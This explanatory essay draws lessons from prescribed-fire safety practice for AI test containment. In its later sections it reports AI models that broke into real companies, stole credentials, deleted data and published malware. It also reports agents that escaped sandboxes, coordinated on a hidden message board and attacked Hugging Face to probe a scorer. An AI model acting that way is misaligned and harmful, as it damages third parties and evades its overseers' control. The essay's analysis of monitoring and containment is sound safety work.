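- The administrator, the burn boss and the person responsible for wildfire response have to meet for a briefing before each authorisation. The administrator and the burn boss must then speak again at set points, including after the checklist and after the test fire.
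- An authorisation lasts only 24 hours, so three days of ignition need three authorisations. Each has to cover drought, the fuel next to the unit and the forecast for the following 7 to 10 days, among other things.
- On the checklist, the burn boss has to record whether everything in the authorisation still holds at the site. The burn boss also has to assess the crew's fatigue and experience and the pressure they are under.
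- The approving administrator or another line officer has to be on the forest for every high-complexity burn and visit the fire line. For moderate-complexity burns, a line officer has to be on the forest 30 to 40 percent of the time.

The other two changes were a briefing on the review for everyone involved in burning and a national contact to oversee the reforms.

The required call after the checklist might have made a difference at Las Dispensas, because a second person could have noticed that most of the forecast humidity range was below the plan's limit. The shorter authorisation would not have corrected the plan's fuel models, though. Correcting them would have depended on how carefully someone checked the plan itself.

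### The rules in 2026

The forms now differ between agencies. The template and standard that NWCG lists as current are older than the Forest Service's review and include none of its changes. Federal agencies still burn under the NWCG standard, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026).

The Forest Service adds stricter rules of its own. The *USFS Line Officer/Agency Administrator's Desk Reference for Fire Program Management* (2025) tells administrators that they must update both the authorisation and the checklist to follow the review. The 2026 interagency standards refer Forest Service staff to the agency's own manual for the details, so the 24-hour limit very probably still applies on national forests. NWCG's minimum would allow a longer authorisation in a national park, for example. The Interior Department merged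 its bureaus' fire programmes into a new U.S. Wildland Fire Service in January 2026, and its staff are working under transition guidance, using the old bureau handbooks for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

A regional forester has to approve any new burn on a national forest, and any continuation of an existing one, when the national preparedness level is 4 or 5. This five-step scale measures how heavily wildfires are drawing on the country's crews and equipment. The same approval is needed whenever the forecast fire danger is "extreme" in the burn's county or a neighbouring one. For 2026, the Forest Service also wants local supervisors and agency leaders to discuss burns once the preparedness level reaches 3, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *Tom Schultz outlines 2026 Forest Service fire strategy*.

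Only an administrator qualified for the burn's complexity may authorise ignition, but the line officer in charge of the unit may prohibit it whatever their own qualification level. This asymmetry is sensible because a cancelled burn usually does less harm than an escaped one.

### What a checklist can miss

The main questions mostly test whether the crew is ready to follow the plan. If the plan is wrong, a burn boss can answer them all honestly and still light a dangerous fire. The preliminary questions help only when something has changed since the planners finished. At Las Dispensas, they might have revealed the contractors' debris, but not the grass that the planners had overlooked when they chose their fuel models.

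A "yes" also gives little information. The fourth question covers both whether the burn boss has a forecast and whether it is favourable, and "favourable" is a matter of opinion. Nobody has to write the forecast humidity next to the limit, although doing so would make a mismatch hard to overlook. The person answering has usually assembled a crew and is waiting to start. NWCG warns that planners who treat the complexity rating as "just another checklist or form" can miss important risks, and treating the go/no-go checklist that way could have the same effect.

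It is hard to tell whether the checklist prevents escapes. The 2022 review team listed causes of escapes but did not estimate how many the checklist had stopped, and because every federal burn requires one, there is no obvious comparison group. Escapes are also rare. The Forest Service lights about 4,500 prescribed fires a year and reports that 99.84 percent go according to plan, which leaves about seven a year that don't. Even if nothing improved, about one year in 14 would have three or fewer by chance, assuming that escapes are independent. Showing that the 2022 changes had worked would therefore take many years of data, and a count of escapes would give a small grass fire the same weight as the Hermits Peak Fire.

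The case for the checklist therefore rests more on common sense than on data. The checklist takes little effort, and it requires a named person to confirm things people easily assume. People made such an assumption about the network in the tests Irregular built for Anthropic.

### Four incidents in Irregular's tests

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, four of them by the same model against the same company.

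In the earliest of the four incidents, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, could not, and went on to break into third parties' systems. Anthropic found this incident in August, after the other three, and has studied it less. It tentatively believes the incident was no more severe than the others.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the model in the four runs against one company. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that also belonged to a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. It obtained passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the three incidents it first disclosed. It also deleted records. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system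 was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed the year 2026. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

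The fourth model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

When Anthropic wrote up the first three incidents, it had managed to reach two of the three companies. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

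### From operational failure to misalignment

In its report of 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make the models behave as intended). The models had been told they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning suggested that they believed it. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

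On 9 September, Anthropic published a different assessment. It still thought proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now also saw two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had said.

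Much of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original run, changed what it could see, and watched whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was not a simulation, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another experiment, they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident.

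Resampling also weakened the encouraging result from July. When researchers restarted the research model, it continued the attack in most new attempts, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. It had assumed it was allowed to attack the real company, and it attacked much less often once it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did. It had not anticipated the problem because it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. In a later simulation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict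 behaviour outside a simulation.

The two explanations are compatible, since an open connection made the incidents possible and the models' reasoning made them worse. For someone planning a test, the connection matters more, because it is much easier to check than a model's judgment. A 30 percent rate of severe harm is also far too high for the model to be the backup when that check fails.

### The check nobody made

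Someone could have found the open connection in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside address from the machine the agent was going to use. If the attempt succeeds, the environment is not isolated and the test should not start. Anthropic says that carefully checking all the internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one route is closed. The check would not have been enough in the OpenAI incident, where the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, but Anthropic's models used an open connection. Since settings can change between tests, an evaluator would need to repeat the check before each one, as a burn boss repeats the checklist on each day of ignition. Anthropic's incidents began in January, and neither company knew about the misconfiguration until late July.

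Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular but doesn't explain what each side had understood. The misunderstanding may have come from how the work was divided. Irregular built the environments, but Anthropic's prompt stated that there was no internet access, so each company could reasonably have supposed that the other had made sure this was true. Irregular was still doing its own investigation when it commented for Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

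The prompt's false statement also made it harder for the models to recognise trouble, much as a burn boss who gives wrong information at the briefing makes it harder for the crew. The models had been told there was no internet access, so they had a reason to treat any system they could reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a prompt that described the connection correctly might have changed their behaviour.

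When a federal burn covers land with several owners, NWCG requires a written agreement on who is responsible for what, and each agency's administrator has to approve the plan. But one burn boss completes the checklist for the whole burn. In its account of the incidents, Anthropic mentions nobody with the equivalent job of confirming for both companies that the network was closed. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside evaluators must meet before they test its unreleased models without safeguards.

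### Meta and Google

Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems and a Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Google and Meta both confirmed the incidents, so three developers have had incidents in tests run by Irregular. This doesn't show that the same misconfiguration caused all of them, or that Irregular is more careless than its competitors. A firm that runs many tests has more chances for something to go wrong, so a fair comparison would need the number of tests it ran without incident.

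A mistake in how a shared contractor sets up its environments can affect several developers at once. Each developer can guard against this by checking for itself that the network is closed, instead of relying on the contractor's word. Contractors could also pass on warnings to their other clients. If Irregular's other clients had heard about the Gemini intrusions in May, Anthropic would have had a reason to check its own tests two months before it did.

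## Contingency resources and the time they need

Before answering the eighth question on the go/no-go checklist, a burn boss has to know that more help will come if the holding crew loses control of the fire. These contingency resources are extra crews, engines or aircraft, which may be waiting at the site or working elsewhere that day.

### What the standard requires

Planners have to decide how large a holding crew each phase needs. NWCG also requires them to consider how the fire would behave outside the unit, where the fuel may be different and the crew may have to chase a spot fire. The contingency plan covers unlikely events that could do great damage. If planners think a burn needs no contingency resources, they have to record why.

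During the burn, the burn boss has to keep a record showing that off-site resources can still arrive within the time the plan allows.

Several burns may name the same engine as a contingency resource. The local fire organisation should then consider whether the area has enough engines for all of them, given the fire danger and any wildfires nearby. Once that engine goes to a fire, it no longer counts as a contingency resource for any other burn. The other burn bosses have to find a replacement or secure their burns, even if those burns are going as planned.

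NWCG notes that most burn bosses expect to succeed, and that many who had to declare a wildfire felt their contingency plans had been inadequate. In 2000, federal agencies disagreed about what contingency resources were, and this delayed help to a burn in New Mexico that later destroyed part of the town of Los Alamos.

### The plan for Cerro Grande

On the evening of 4 May 2000, National Park Service staff lit a burn near the summit of Cerro Grande, a mountain in Bandelier National Monument. They planned to treat about 1,000 acres in three phases, starting with the grassland at the top. Los Alamos and its national laboratory were a few miles away.

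The Bandelier staff had underestimated the burn's complexity. Under the Park Service's system, a planner scored elements such as safety, fuels and logistics, multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results. A total of 40 to 90 meant low complexity, 91 to 140 moderate and 141 to 200 high. The scores should have been 1, 3 or 5, but the staff used 1, 2 or 3. Their total was 87, which rated the burn as low complexity, but the correct values would have given 137, a moderate rating, according to the Fire Investigation Team's *Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire Investigation Report* (2000).

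On the mistaken scale, no burn could have scored above 120, so even the most dangerous one would have counted as moderate. The investigators also thought the staff had underrated several elements, which suggests that even 137 was too low. In *Fire Management*, testimony to Congress for its auditors, the General Accounting Office, Hill (2000) blamed the error on incorrect instructions that the Park Service had issued to all its parks, and linked the low rating to a shortage of firefighters at the burn.

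On the day of the burn, the superintendent approved an amended plan that required two hand crews and two fire engines to be available within four hours, but nobody ordered them or put them on standby. The plan's go/no-go checklist had an item on whether the backup was adequate under worst-case conditions and whether a standing order with the dispatch office was complete. The investigators found nobody had filled in the checklist. The fire managers told the auditors they had gone through every item but had not recorded their answers because policy did not require it.

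### Calling for help

About 20 people began the burn by lighting strips of grass along the boundary and putting out both edges of each strip, which left a burned buffer. This took more time and water than they expected. They stopped putting out the inner edge and let the fire spread down into the unit. After that, they had too few people to stop it from moving downhill. By about 2:00 in the morning, most of the crew were exhausted and left the mountain to rest, while six people stayed.

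At 3:00 the burn boss phoned the dispatch office to order a helicopter and a 20-person crew, and was told to call back in the morning. The burn boss started calling again at 6:30 and got through at about 7:30. The dispatcher then told the park's fire management officer that the burn would have to become a wildfire before it could have these resources. They eventually agreed that the dispatcher would order the crew and helicopter for a wildfire already burning on the national forest and divert them to Cerro Grande.

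At about 10:00 the fire crossed the control line on the northeast side, and the few people there could not contain it. The helicopter arrived at about 10:30. The crew arrived at 11:00 according to the main text of the Fire Investigation Team's report, but at 12:30 according to an appendix. At about 13:00 the burn boss declared a wildfire.

Park staff also mistakenly believed that the project could pay for only one crew, one helicopter and one aerial drop of fire retardant. This belief contributed to the decision to declare a wildfire.

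Hill calculated that help took seven to nine hours to arrive after the first request. Help within four hours of the 3:00 a.m. call would have arrived by 7:00, about three hours before the fire crossed the line. But the plan did not define when the four hours began. If they began with the 7:30 call, a crew arriving at 11:00 was on time. A response time therefore needs a defined starting point and someone available to answer the phone overnight.

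### Two meanings of "contingency"

The Park Service staff thought that once they had confirmed the resources in their plan were available, they could get them on request. The dispatcher and the regional coordinators thought contingency resources were for burns that had already become wildfires. Hill found no standard definition of contingency resources in the agencies' policies.

The dispatcher had some reason to be reluctant, since wildfires were burning in the area, crews were scarce, and the Park Service had chosen to light this fire. But on the dispatcher's reading, the burn had no contingency resources, only the help that any wildfire would get after control had failed. The burn boss had asked for help seven hours before the fire crossed the line, when extra people would have been most useful. If the dispatch office was not willing to send them then, the Park Service should not have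 lit the fire. Hill similarly concluded that a burn should not proceed if the resources in its plan cannot be provided when needed.

An independent review board then examined the investigators' work. In a summary that appeared alongside the Fire Investigation Team's *The Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire*, the board called on agencies to define contingency resources, ensure they are available and include their cost in the project's budget. A crew on standby costs money even when nothing goes wrong, so a manager with a tight budget has a reason to leave it out. The current NWCG standard clears up most of the confusion over availability, but it lets agencies or local offices decide whether to pay off-site resources while they wait.

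### What the fire destroyed, and whether the delay mattered

After the declaration, the fire managers considered building a line across the bottom of the fire but rejected the idea because crews would have had to work among dead trees and they had too few people. Instead they used control lines further out and burned the vegetation between those lines and the fire, down to State Route 4. On 7 May, gusts of up to 50 mph drove fire out of this area and off the monument.

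The fire entered Los Alamos on 10 May. More than 18,000 people had to leave their homes. Hill reported that the fire burned almost 48,000 acres, destroyed or damaged about 280 homes, destroyed 40 laboratory structures and displaced more than 400 families. Estimates put the damage at about $1 billion, and Congress passed a law to compensate the victims.

The investigators disagreed about the effect of the delay. According to their report, the late arrival affected control of a single spot fire but not the eventual escape. But in an appendix, one of the team's fire behaviour analysts argued that a crew on site that morning would probably have contained the fire where it crossed the line. There would then have been no wildfire declaration, no burning along State Route 4 and no source for the embers of 7 May. Hill also thought that without the delay the fire might never have got out of control.

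The finding is right that the late crew was not the immediate cause, since the escape came from fire that the managers added later. But they added it because they were fighting a declared wildfire, and the analyst explains how they came to be doing that. The analyst assumes that the fire would have died down in the damp timber below the grass. This has some support, because crews had tried and failed to light that timber overnight, and the strong winds of 7 May did not seem to revive the area burned on the first night. So the delay probably did matter, though nobody can be sure what two more days of wind and drought would have done.

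The first investigators had only about a week. The National Park Service's *Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire Board of Inquiry Final Report* (2001) followed months of interviews and criticised their report as "not always consistent with the facts". The board found that individuals had followed the agency's policies but the policies, taken together, were seriously inadequate. It also doubted that anyone would ever identify a single cause.

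### The arithmetic of delay

Another appendix to the investigation shows how quickly the need for people can grow. In the first night's conditions, containing a spot fire at five acres required 7 chains (about 460 feet) of control line an hour, and the people on site could build 38. In the weather forecast for the next afternoon, the same task required 28 chains an hour, but most of those people had left by then. The crew that eventually came could build 40 chains an hour.

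Waiting also lets the fire grow. In steady wind and uniform fuel, a fire that starts at one point grows longer and wider in proportion to time, so its area grows roughly with the square of time. Doubling the response time therefore roughly quadruples the area.

Suppose a fire grows as an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, and its length increases by 10 chains an hour, the fastest spread the Cerro Grande plan allowed in fallen needles.

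| Delay before a crew starts work | Length | Area | Edge to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 chains | 4 acres | 24 chains |
| 2 hours | 20 chains | 16 acres | 48 chains |
| 4 hours | 40 chains | 63 acres | 97 chains |
| 8 hours | 80 chains (1 mile) | 251 acres | 194 chains |

The fire's edge grows only in proportion to time, but it keeps growing while the crew works. In this example it lengthens by about 24 chains an hour, so a crew that builds 40 chains of line an hour gains only 16. If the whole edge kept spreading until surrounded, the crew would need about an hour and a half to surround it after a one-hour delay, and about 12 hours after an eight-hour delay. These estimates are somewhat high, because each finished stretch of line stops the fire behind it. If the fire spread twice as fast, its edge would grow by 48 chains an hour and the crew would never catch up.

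These figures are a guide to the first few hours at best. A fire that crosses a line along a broad front starts with a long edge, so its area at first grows more nearly in proportion to time than to its square. Over several days, the weather matters more than the time elapsed. By Hill's figures, the Cerro Grande fire had burned 550 acres by 7 May, 3,040 by 8 May and 3,700 by 9 May. The wind was strongest between the first two of those figures, when growth with the square of time would have brought the fire to only about 1,000 acres.

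### What an agent can do before someone stops it

The most direct way to measure delay in an AI test is to count the actions an agent takes before someone stops it. If a single agent issues a command every 12 seconds, it will issue 150 during a half-hour response and 300 during a one-hour response, so doubling the response time only doubles the number of commands.

The number of agents using an opening can grow faster when agents help each other. In the July incident, one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials and posted them where agents in later runs could find them, according to OpenAI's technical report. If that number rises steadily from zero, the agents' total actions grow with the square of time, like the area of a fire.

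The number of actions is a poor measure of harm, though. Most of the 150 commands might be failed attempts to connect, and one might delete a database. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour, but 15 real systems ran it.

The total delay also includes the time it takes to detect an escape. The people on Cerro Grande could see their fire, and their long wait came after they asked for help. OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on 8 July, but the company did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July and began containing it the next day. At 300 commands an hour, cutting the response time from 30 minutes to 15 would prevent 75 commands, while detecting an escape one day sooner would prevent 7,200. An evaluator without live monitoring should probably add it before working on a faster response.

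### What an evaluator can hold in reserve

The holding resources of a test are its sandbox and whatever monitoring runs during normal operation. An evaluator could hold several things in reserve in case those fail:

- A second barrier that does not depend on the first.
- A switch that halts every run of one kind. Ending a single run is not enough if others have the same open connection or can use what the first agent left behind.
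- Staff on call at all hours who know how to use the switch. Some of the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved more than a day of active work, so an alert may well come at night.
- Contacts at hosting services and software registries who can suspend an account, remove a package or replace stolen credentials.
- Forensic tools, including logs that the agent cannot alter and a way to preserve a copy of an affected machine before anyone cleans it up.

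The second barrier is the hardest to get right, because two barriers can share a weakness. If each fails in one test in 100 and the failures are independent, both will fail in one test in 10,000. But a single flaw may defeat both if they rely on the same software. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where one agent gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. Separate network controls blocked it, but it then got past them through the internal service that supplied agents with software packages.

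Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Since then, Anthropic has moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to sandboxes with stronger isolation. It has also built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This reduces the response time for this kind of escape almost to zero, provided the classifier detects it. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the classifier misses one, which is a good reason to keep the stronger sandbox as a backup.

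Anthropic also wants outside evaluators to have the model attack its own sandbox before the real test. It wants them to supervise the attempt closely, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and to tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. This is a better test fire than most crews can arrange, because the evaluator can observe an escape while another barrier still contains the model. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This is similar to Hill's rule that a burn should not start without its contingency resources.

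Anthropic's classifier ends only the task that triggered it, whereas a switch could end every run of one kind. AISI made a broader stop in July, ending all its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI had done something similar on 5 July, before the Hugging Face intrusion, after agents compromised its package service. It took the affected installation offline and revoked the agents' credentials, which cut off every run that depended on them. It also preserved the installation's storage so investigators could examine what the agents had done.

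OpenAI had staff on call at the time, but warnings did not always reach the right people. In late May, one internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but by early July the leaders responsible for incident response had still not grasped the importance of those messages. OpenAI's plan now includes a more centralised incident response process, better monitoring and alerts, and several layers of containment.

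Evaluators could adopt NWCG's rule about shared resources. If one security team is on call for ten tests and an escape occupies the whole team, the other nine have no reserve and should pause until someone else can cover them. An evaluator should also try the stop switch before a test and time how long it takes to work. Until then, a promise to halt every run within five minutes is no more reliable than the four hours in the Bandelier plan.

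Contacts at outside companies have received less attention, and Anthropic does not include them among its August changes. When Mythos 5 published its package, PyPI's own security systems removed it before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed, so a contact there would not have helped. Contacts could have helped later, since Anthropic had still reached only two of the three affected companies when it wrote up its first incidents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have exposed credentials replaced, before it had worked out that its own agents were probably behind the intrusion. OpenAI was right to do this first, because replacing a credential takes little effort and a stolen one can still be used after every run has stopped.

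## Triggers for stopping, and who may call a stop

A burn boss with an engine on standby still has to decide when to send for it and when to stop lighting. Planners make part of that decision in advance by writing trigger points into the contingency plan, each of which pairs a condition with an action. If the wind shifts to the south, a third spot fire starts, or flames cross a mapped road, the crew takes the action listed in the plan.

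### What a trigger point contains

NWCG calls these conditions "management action points". Most are places, because a crew can see when fire reaches a road or a ridge. Others are dates, weather readings or staff shortages. For a burn lasting weeks, NWCG suggests adding a drought limit, such as a reading above 600 on the Keetch-Byram index, which runs from 0 for saturated soil to 800 for the most severe drought.

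In NWCG's worked example, a river and a canyon road separate the burn from a housing development at Bear Creek. The trigger is fire taking hold south of the road after burning trees throw embers across it. Three actions follow:

- The holding supervisor or burn boss starts work along a ridge that protects the houses, with engines and firefighters who must arrive within one to two hours.
- The burn boss immediately discusses with the ignition and holding supervisors whether to keep lighting or secure the burn.
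- The burn boss or district ranger contacts the sheriff within two hours about a possible evacuation.

The planner chose the trigger by working backwards from the damage. A fire south of the road would threaten the houses within 24 hours, so crews have to control it within 12, and help has to arrive within two. A trigger closer to the houses would leave too little time to get help and control the fire. NWCG wants crews to act before the fire forces them to, because by then it "may be too late".

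The second action in the example is weak, though. It requires only a discussion about stopping, which adds little because a careful burn boss would already be reconsidering whether to continue. NWCG advises planners to use the word "consider" when they list actions. Some flexibility is justified, because if a crew stops with unburned fuel between the fire and the control line, the fire may spread toward the line later, when fewer people are there. It can be safer to keep lighting until the burned ground reaches a road. Planners can mark internal lines where the crew could stop partway through, and a trigger could then require the crew to stop at the next one unless the burn boss records a reason to continue.

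NWCG also warns planners not to write a trigger for every possible event. It suggests they focus on the places most likely to cause trouble and ask what would happen if two or three things went wrong at once, as they did in almost every major prescribed fire disaster.

### Why planners set triggers before ignition

Cancelling a burn before ignition wastes only a morning. By mid-afternoon the agency has paid the crew, used up a rare day of suitable weather and burned half the unit. Carrying on recovers none of this, but people find it hard to ignore. They also tend to judge each problem against the last one, so if the first spot fire went out easily, the second looks manageable too. Someone who sets a limit at a desk in the winter isn't under pressure to finish a burn.

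At Las Dispensas, the crew paused ignition after the second spot fire, then resumed and soon had several more. A rule ending ignition for the day after a second spot fire would have prevented the restart. The burn might still have escaped, because there was already fire on the hillside, but the crew would have had less fire to contain.

A fixed limit set early will sometimes end a burn that would have gone well, because the planner knows less about conditions on the day than the burn boss does.

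### Declaring a wildfire

Every plan also has a final trigger for declaring the burn a wildfire, which is met when the crew and its reserves cannot regain control in time. NWCG allows the person with authority to make this declaration to apply it to only part of the burn. After the declaration, agency policy may restrict the tactics that crews can use.

Stopping ignition is a much smaller step than a declaration. The burn boss can do it within minutes and reverse it an hour later. A declaration changes who is in command and brings a mandatory review, so a burn boss who expects the review to look for fault has a reason to wait. This is another argument for early triggers that require only a pause, because the burn boss can pause without admitting that the burn has failed.

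AI developers have a formal status similar to a wildfire declaration, the "security incident", which brings in a response team. But in August 2026 OpenAI was still developing a framework to define which model behaviours require escalation and how staff should respond to each.

### Turning down an assignment

Trigger points cover only the dangers the planner thought of. A firefighter who sees another danger can refuse to work in it. The *Incident Response Pocket Guide*, which American wildland firefighters carry, allows anyone to turn down an assignment if it breaks safe working practices, conditions make it unsafe, they lack the qualifications or experience, or the equipment is defective. They have to tell their supervisor directly and, where they can, propose a safer way to do the job.

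When somebody turns down an assignment, the supervisor must inform the safety officer or, if there isn't one, someone senior in the command. A supervisor who offers the same assignment to another crew must tell them that somebody turned it down and why.

A refusal does not stop the operation, because the burn boss may carry on with another crew or another method. The protocol guarantees that the objection reaches someone with more authority and anyone asked to take over the job. But the protocol works only if somebody is willing to refuse, and at Las Dispensas people with doubts accepted the assignment.

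Staff at OpenAI seem to have had less protection against being ignored. Months before the July intrusion, two employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was appropriately monitoring the newest models during tests, the New York Times reported in September 2026 (reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, no new protections followed.

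The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw the messages, and their concern turned out to be justified. OpenAI has since confirmed that the monitors it used to read models' written reasoning were not running on the tests from which its agents escaped. A protocol like the firefighters' would have required someone to pass the warning on to the people running the next test, though it would not have required the executives to stop.

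### Four triggers for an isolated test

OpenAI meant the agents in the July tests to have no access to the internet and no contact with one another. The same was true of many of the training runs in which the trouble began. An evaluator could have turned that design into triggers before the first run:

| Condition | Required action |
|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet without permission | End every run with the same connection |
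| Agents in separate runs exchange messages | Pause those runs and tell the head of incident response |
| An agent acts on internal systems outside its sandbox | Pause the whole test |
| An agent gains control of a service that other runs share | Take the service offline, and restart only when someone outside the testing team agrees |

The first three rules could have been written in advance without predicting how the agents would get out, because they only restate what the isolation was for. The fourth would have been less obvious beforehand, since someone would have had to see the shared service as a way out.

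The agents got out by exploiting flaws in the internal service that supplied them with software packages, then used exposed and stolen credentials to enter other people's systems.

### May: isolation fails twice

The first signs came from training runs, not hacking tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent working on a spreadsheet task on 8 May could not open the links it needed. It tried and failed to reach the internet, but left a file in the package service. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet and created material on Hugging Face under other people's accounts. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion.

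In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission, so somebody at OpenAI knew then that both kinds of isolation had failed. OpenAI has not said which team this was, what it did next or whether it had the authority to end a training run.

The first two rules in the table would have stopped the runs and, more importantly, alerted the head of incident response. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, uses "should have". For the May observation, "should have" is fairer.

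Still, the team was looking at agents asking each other for missing files, not an attack on another company. Models often find unintended shortcuts in training, and OpenAI describes closing them off as constant work. Seeing this as one more shortcut would have been an ordinary mistake. A fixed rule is most useful in such cases because it applies even when the event looks minor.

Carrying on may also have made the models behave worse. The internal research model that later drove the intrusion was trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply as the run went on. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced this behaviour. A late stop can therefore do a kind of harm in AI training that it cannot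 do on a burn, because a fire does not learn how to cross the next control line by burning for another week.

### 27 June: the alert that staff explained

By late June the agents were also active in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. On 26 June some of them gained administrator control of the package service. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network.

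OpenAI wrote that the on-call staff "advised" that nobody needed to stop the run, which leaves open whether anyone else had the final say. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff "determined" this, which makes them the people who decided.

The third rule would have required a pause, because the responders already knew that agents were acting outside their sandboxes. They did not need to know about the administrator access, which OpenAI discovered only on 5 July.

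They may have found the explanation reassuring, because a hacking test produces scanning and break-ins by design, and security staff must often trace an alert to a test and close it. But this test allowed agents to attack only their assigned targets, not the network around them. A fire lookout still treats smoke beyond the control line as a problem after learning that it comes from the agency's own burn.

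A pause would probably have meant losing a few days of results. It might also have exposed the administrator access after one day instead of nine, since responders found it on 5 July once they examined the service. Hindsight matters less here than in May, because the people on call had the relevant facts and faced the right question, whether to stop, but had no rule for deciding it.

### 5 to 8 July: two days' pause

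Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity knocked out the package service. The next day, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created and other evidence that agents controlled the service, and they took it offline. They opened the incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt service online by 01:16 the next morning. They removed the credential that the runs had shared, blocked the flaw that the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the service's developer.

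Tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent was on the internet again.

*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) counts 5 July among OpenAI's missed chances, along with the May observation and the June alert. That is a little harsh, because this time OpenAI did stop, and its mistake was in how it restarted.

The responders treated the problem as a break-in: they found the hole, closed it and reopened the service. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, which showed only that one route was closed. The rebuild also erased the message board, which the leaders in charge did not know about. The repairs did not address why agents had spent more than a week attacking the infrastructure around them, or whether they would look for another hole. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident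 and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, even after the July intrusion the company at first saw a security issue, and only later a problem with how its models behaved when tasks were hard.

The conditions for continuing a burn are as strict as those for stopping it. NWCG lets a burn continue after a contingency only if the crew has brought it back within its plan, and on a national forest each new day of ignition needs a new authorisation. OpenAI has not named whoever approved the restart on 7 July. In late August it said it still had to clarify who owned certain decisions, including the approval of restarts.

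The fourth rule would have brought in someone from outside the testing team. That person might have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, and so heard from the team that had noticed the message board in May. They might equally have found the repairs sound and agreed to the restart. The rule would have helped more if it had also required live monitoring of the first runs after a restart.

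### 8 to 20 July: nobody watching

The restarted tests involved tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents joined a new message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Jackson and Ford report that the internal research model ran 95 percent of the agents.

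Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers, but they believed the automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

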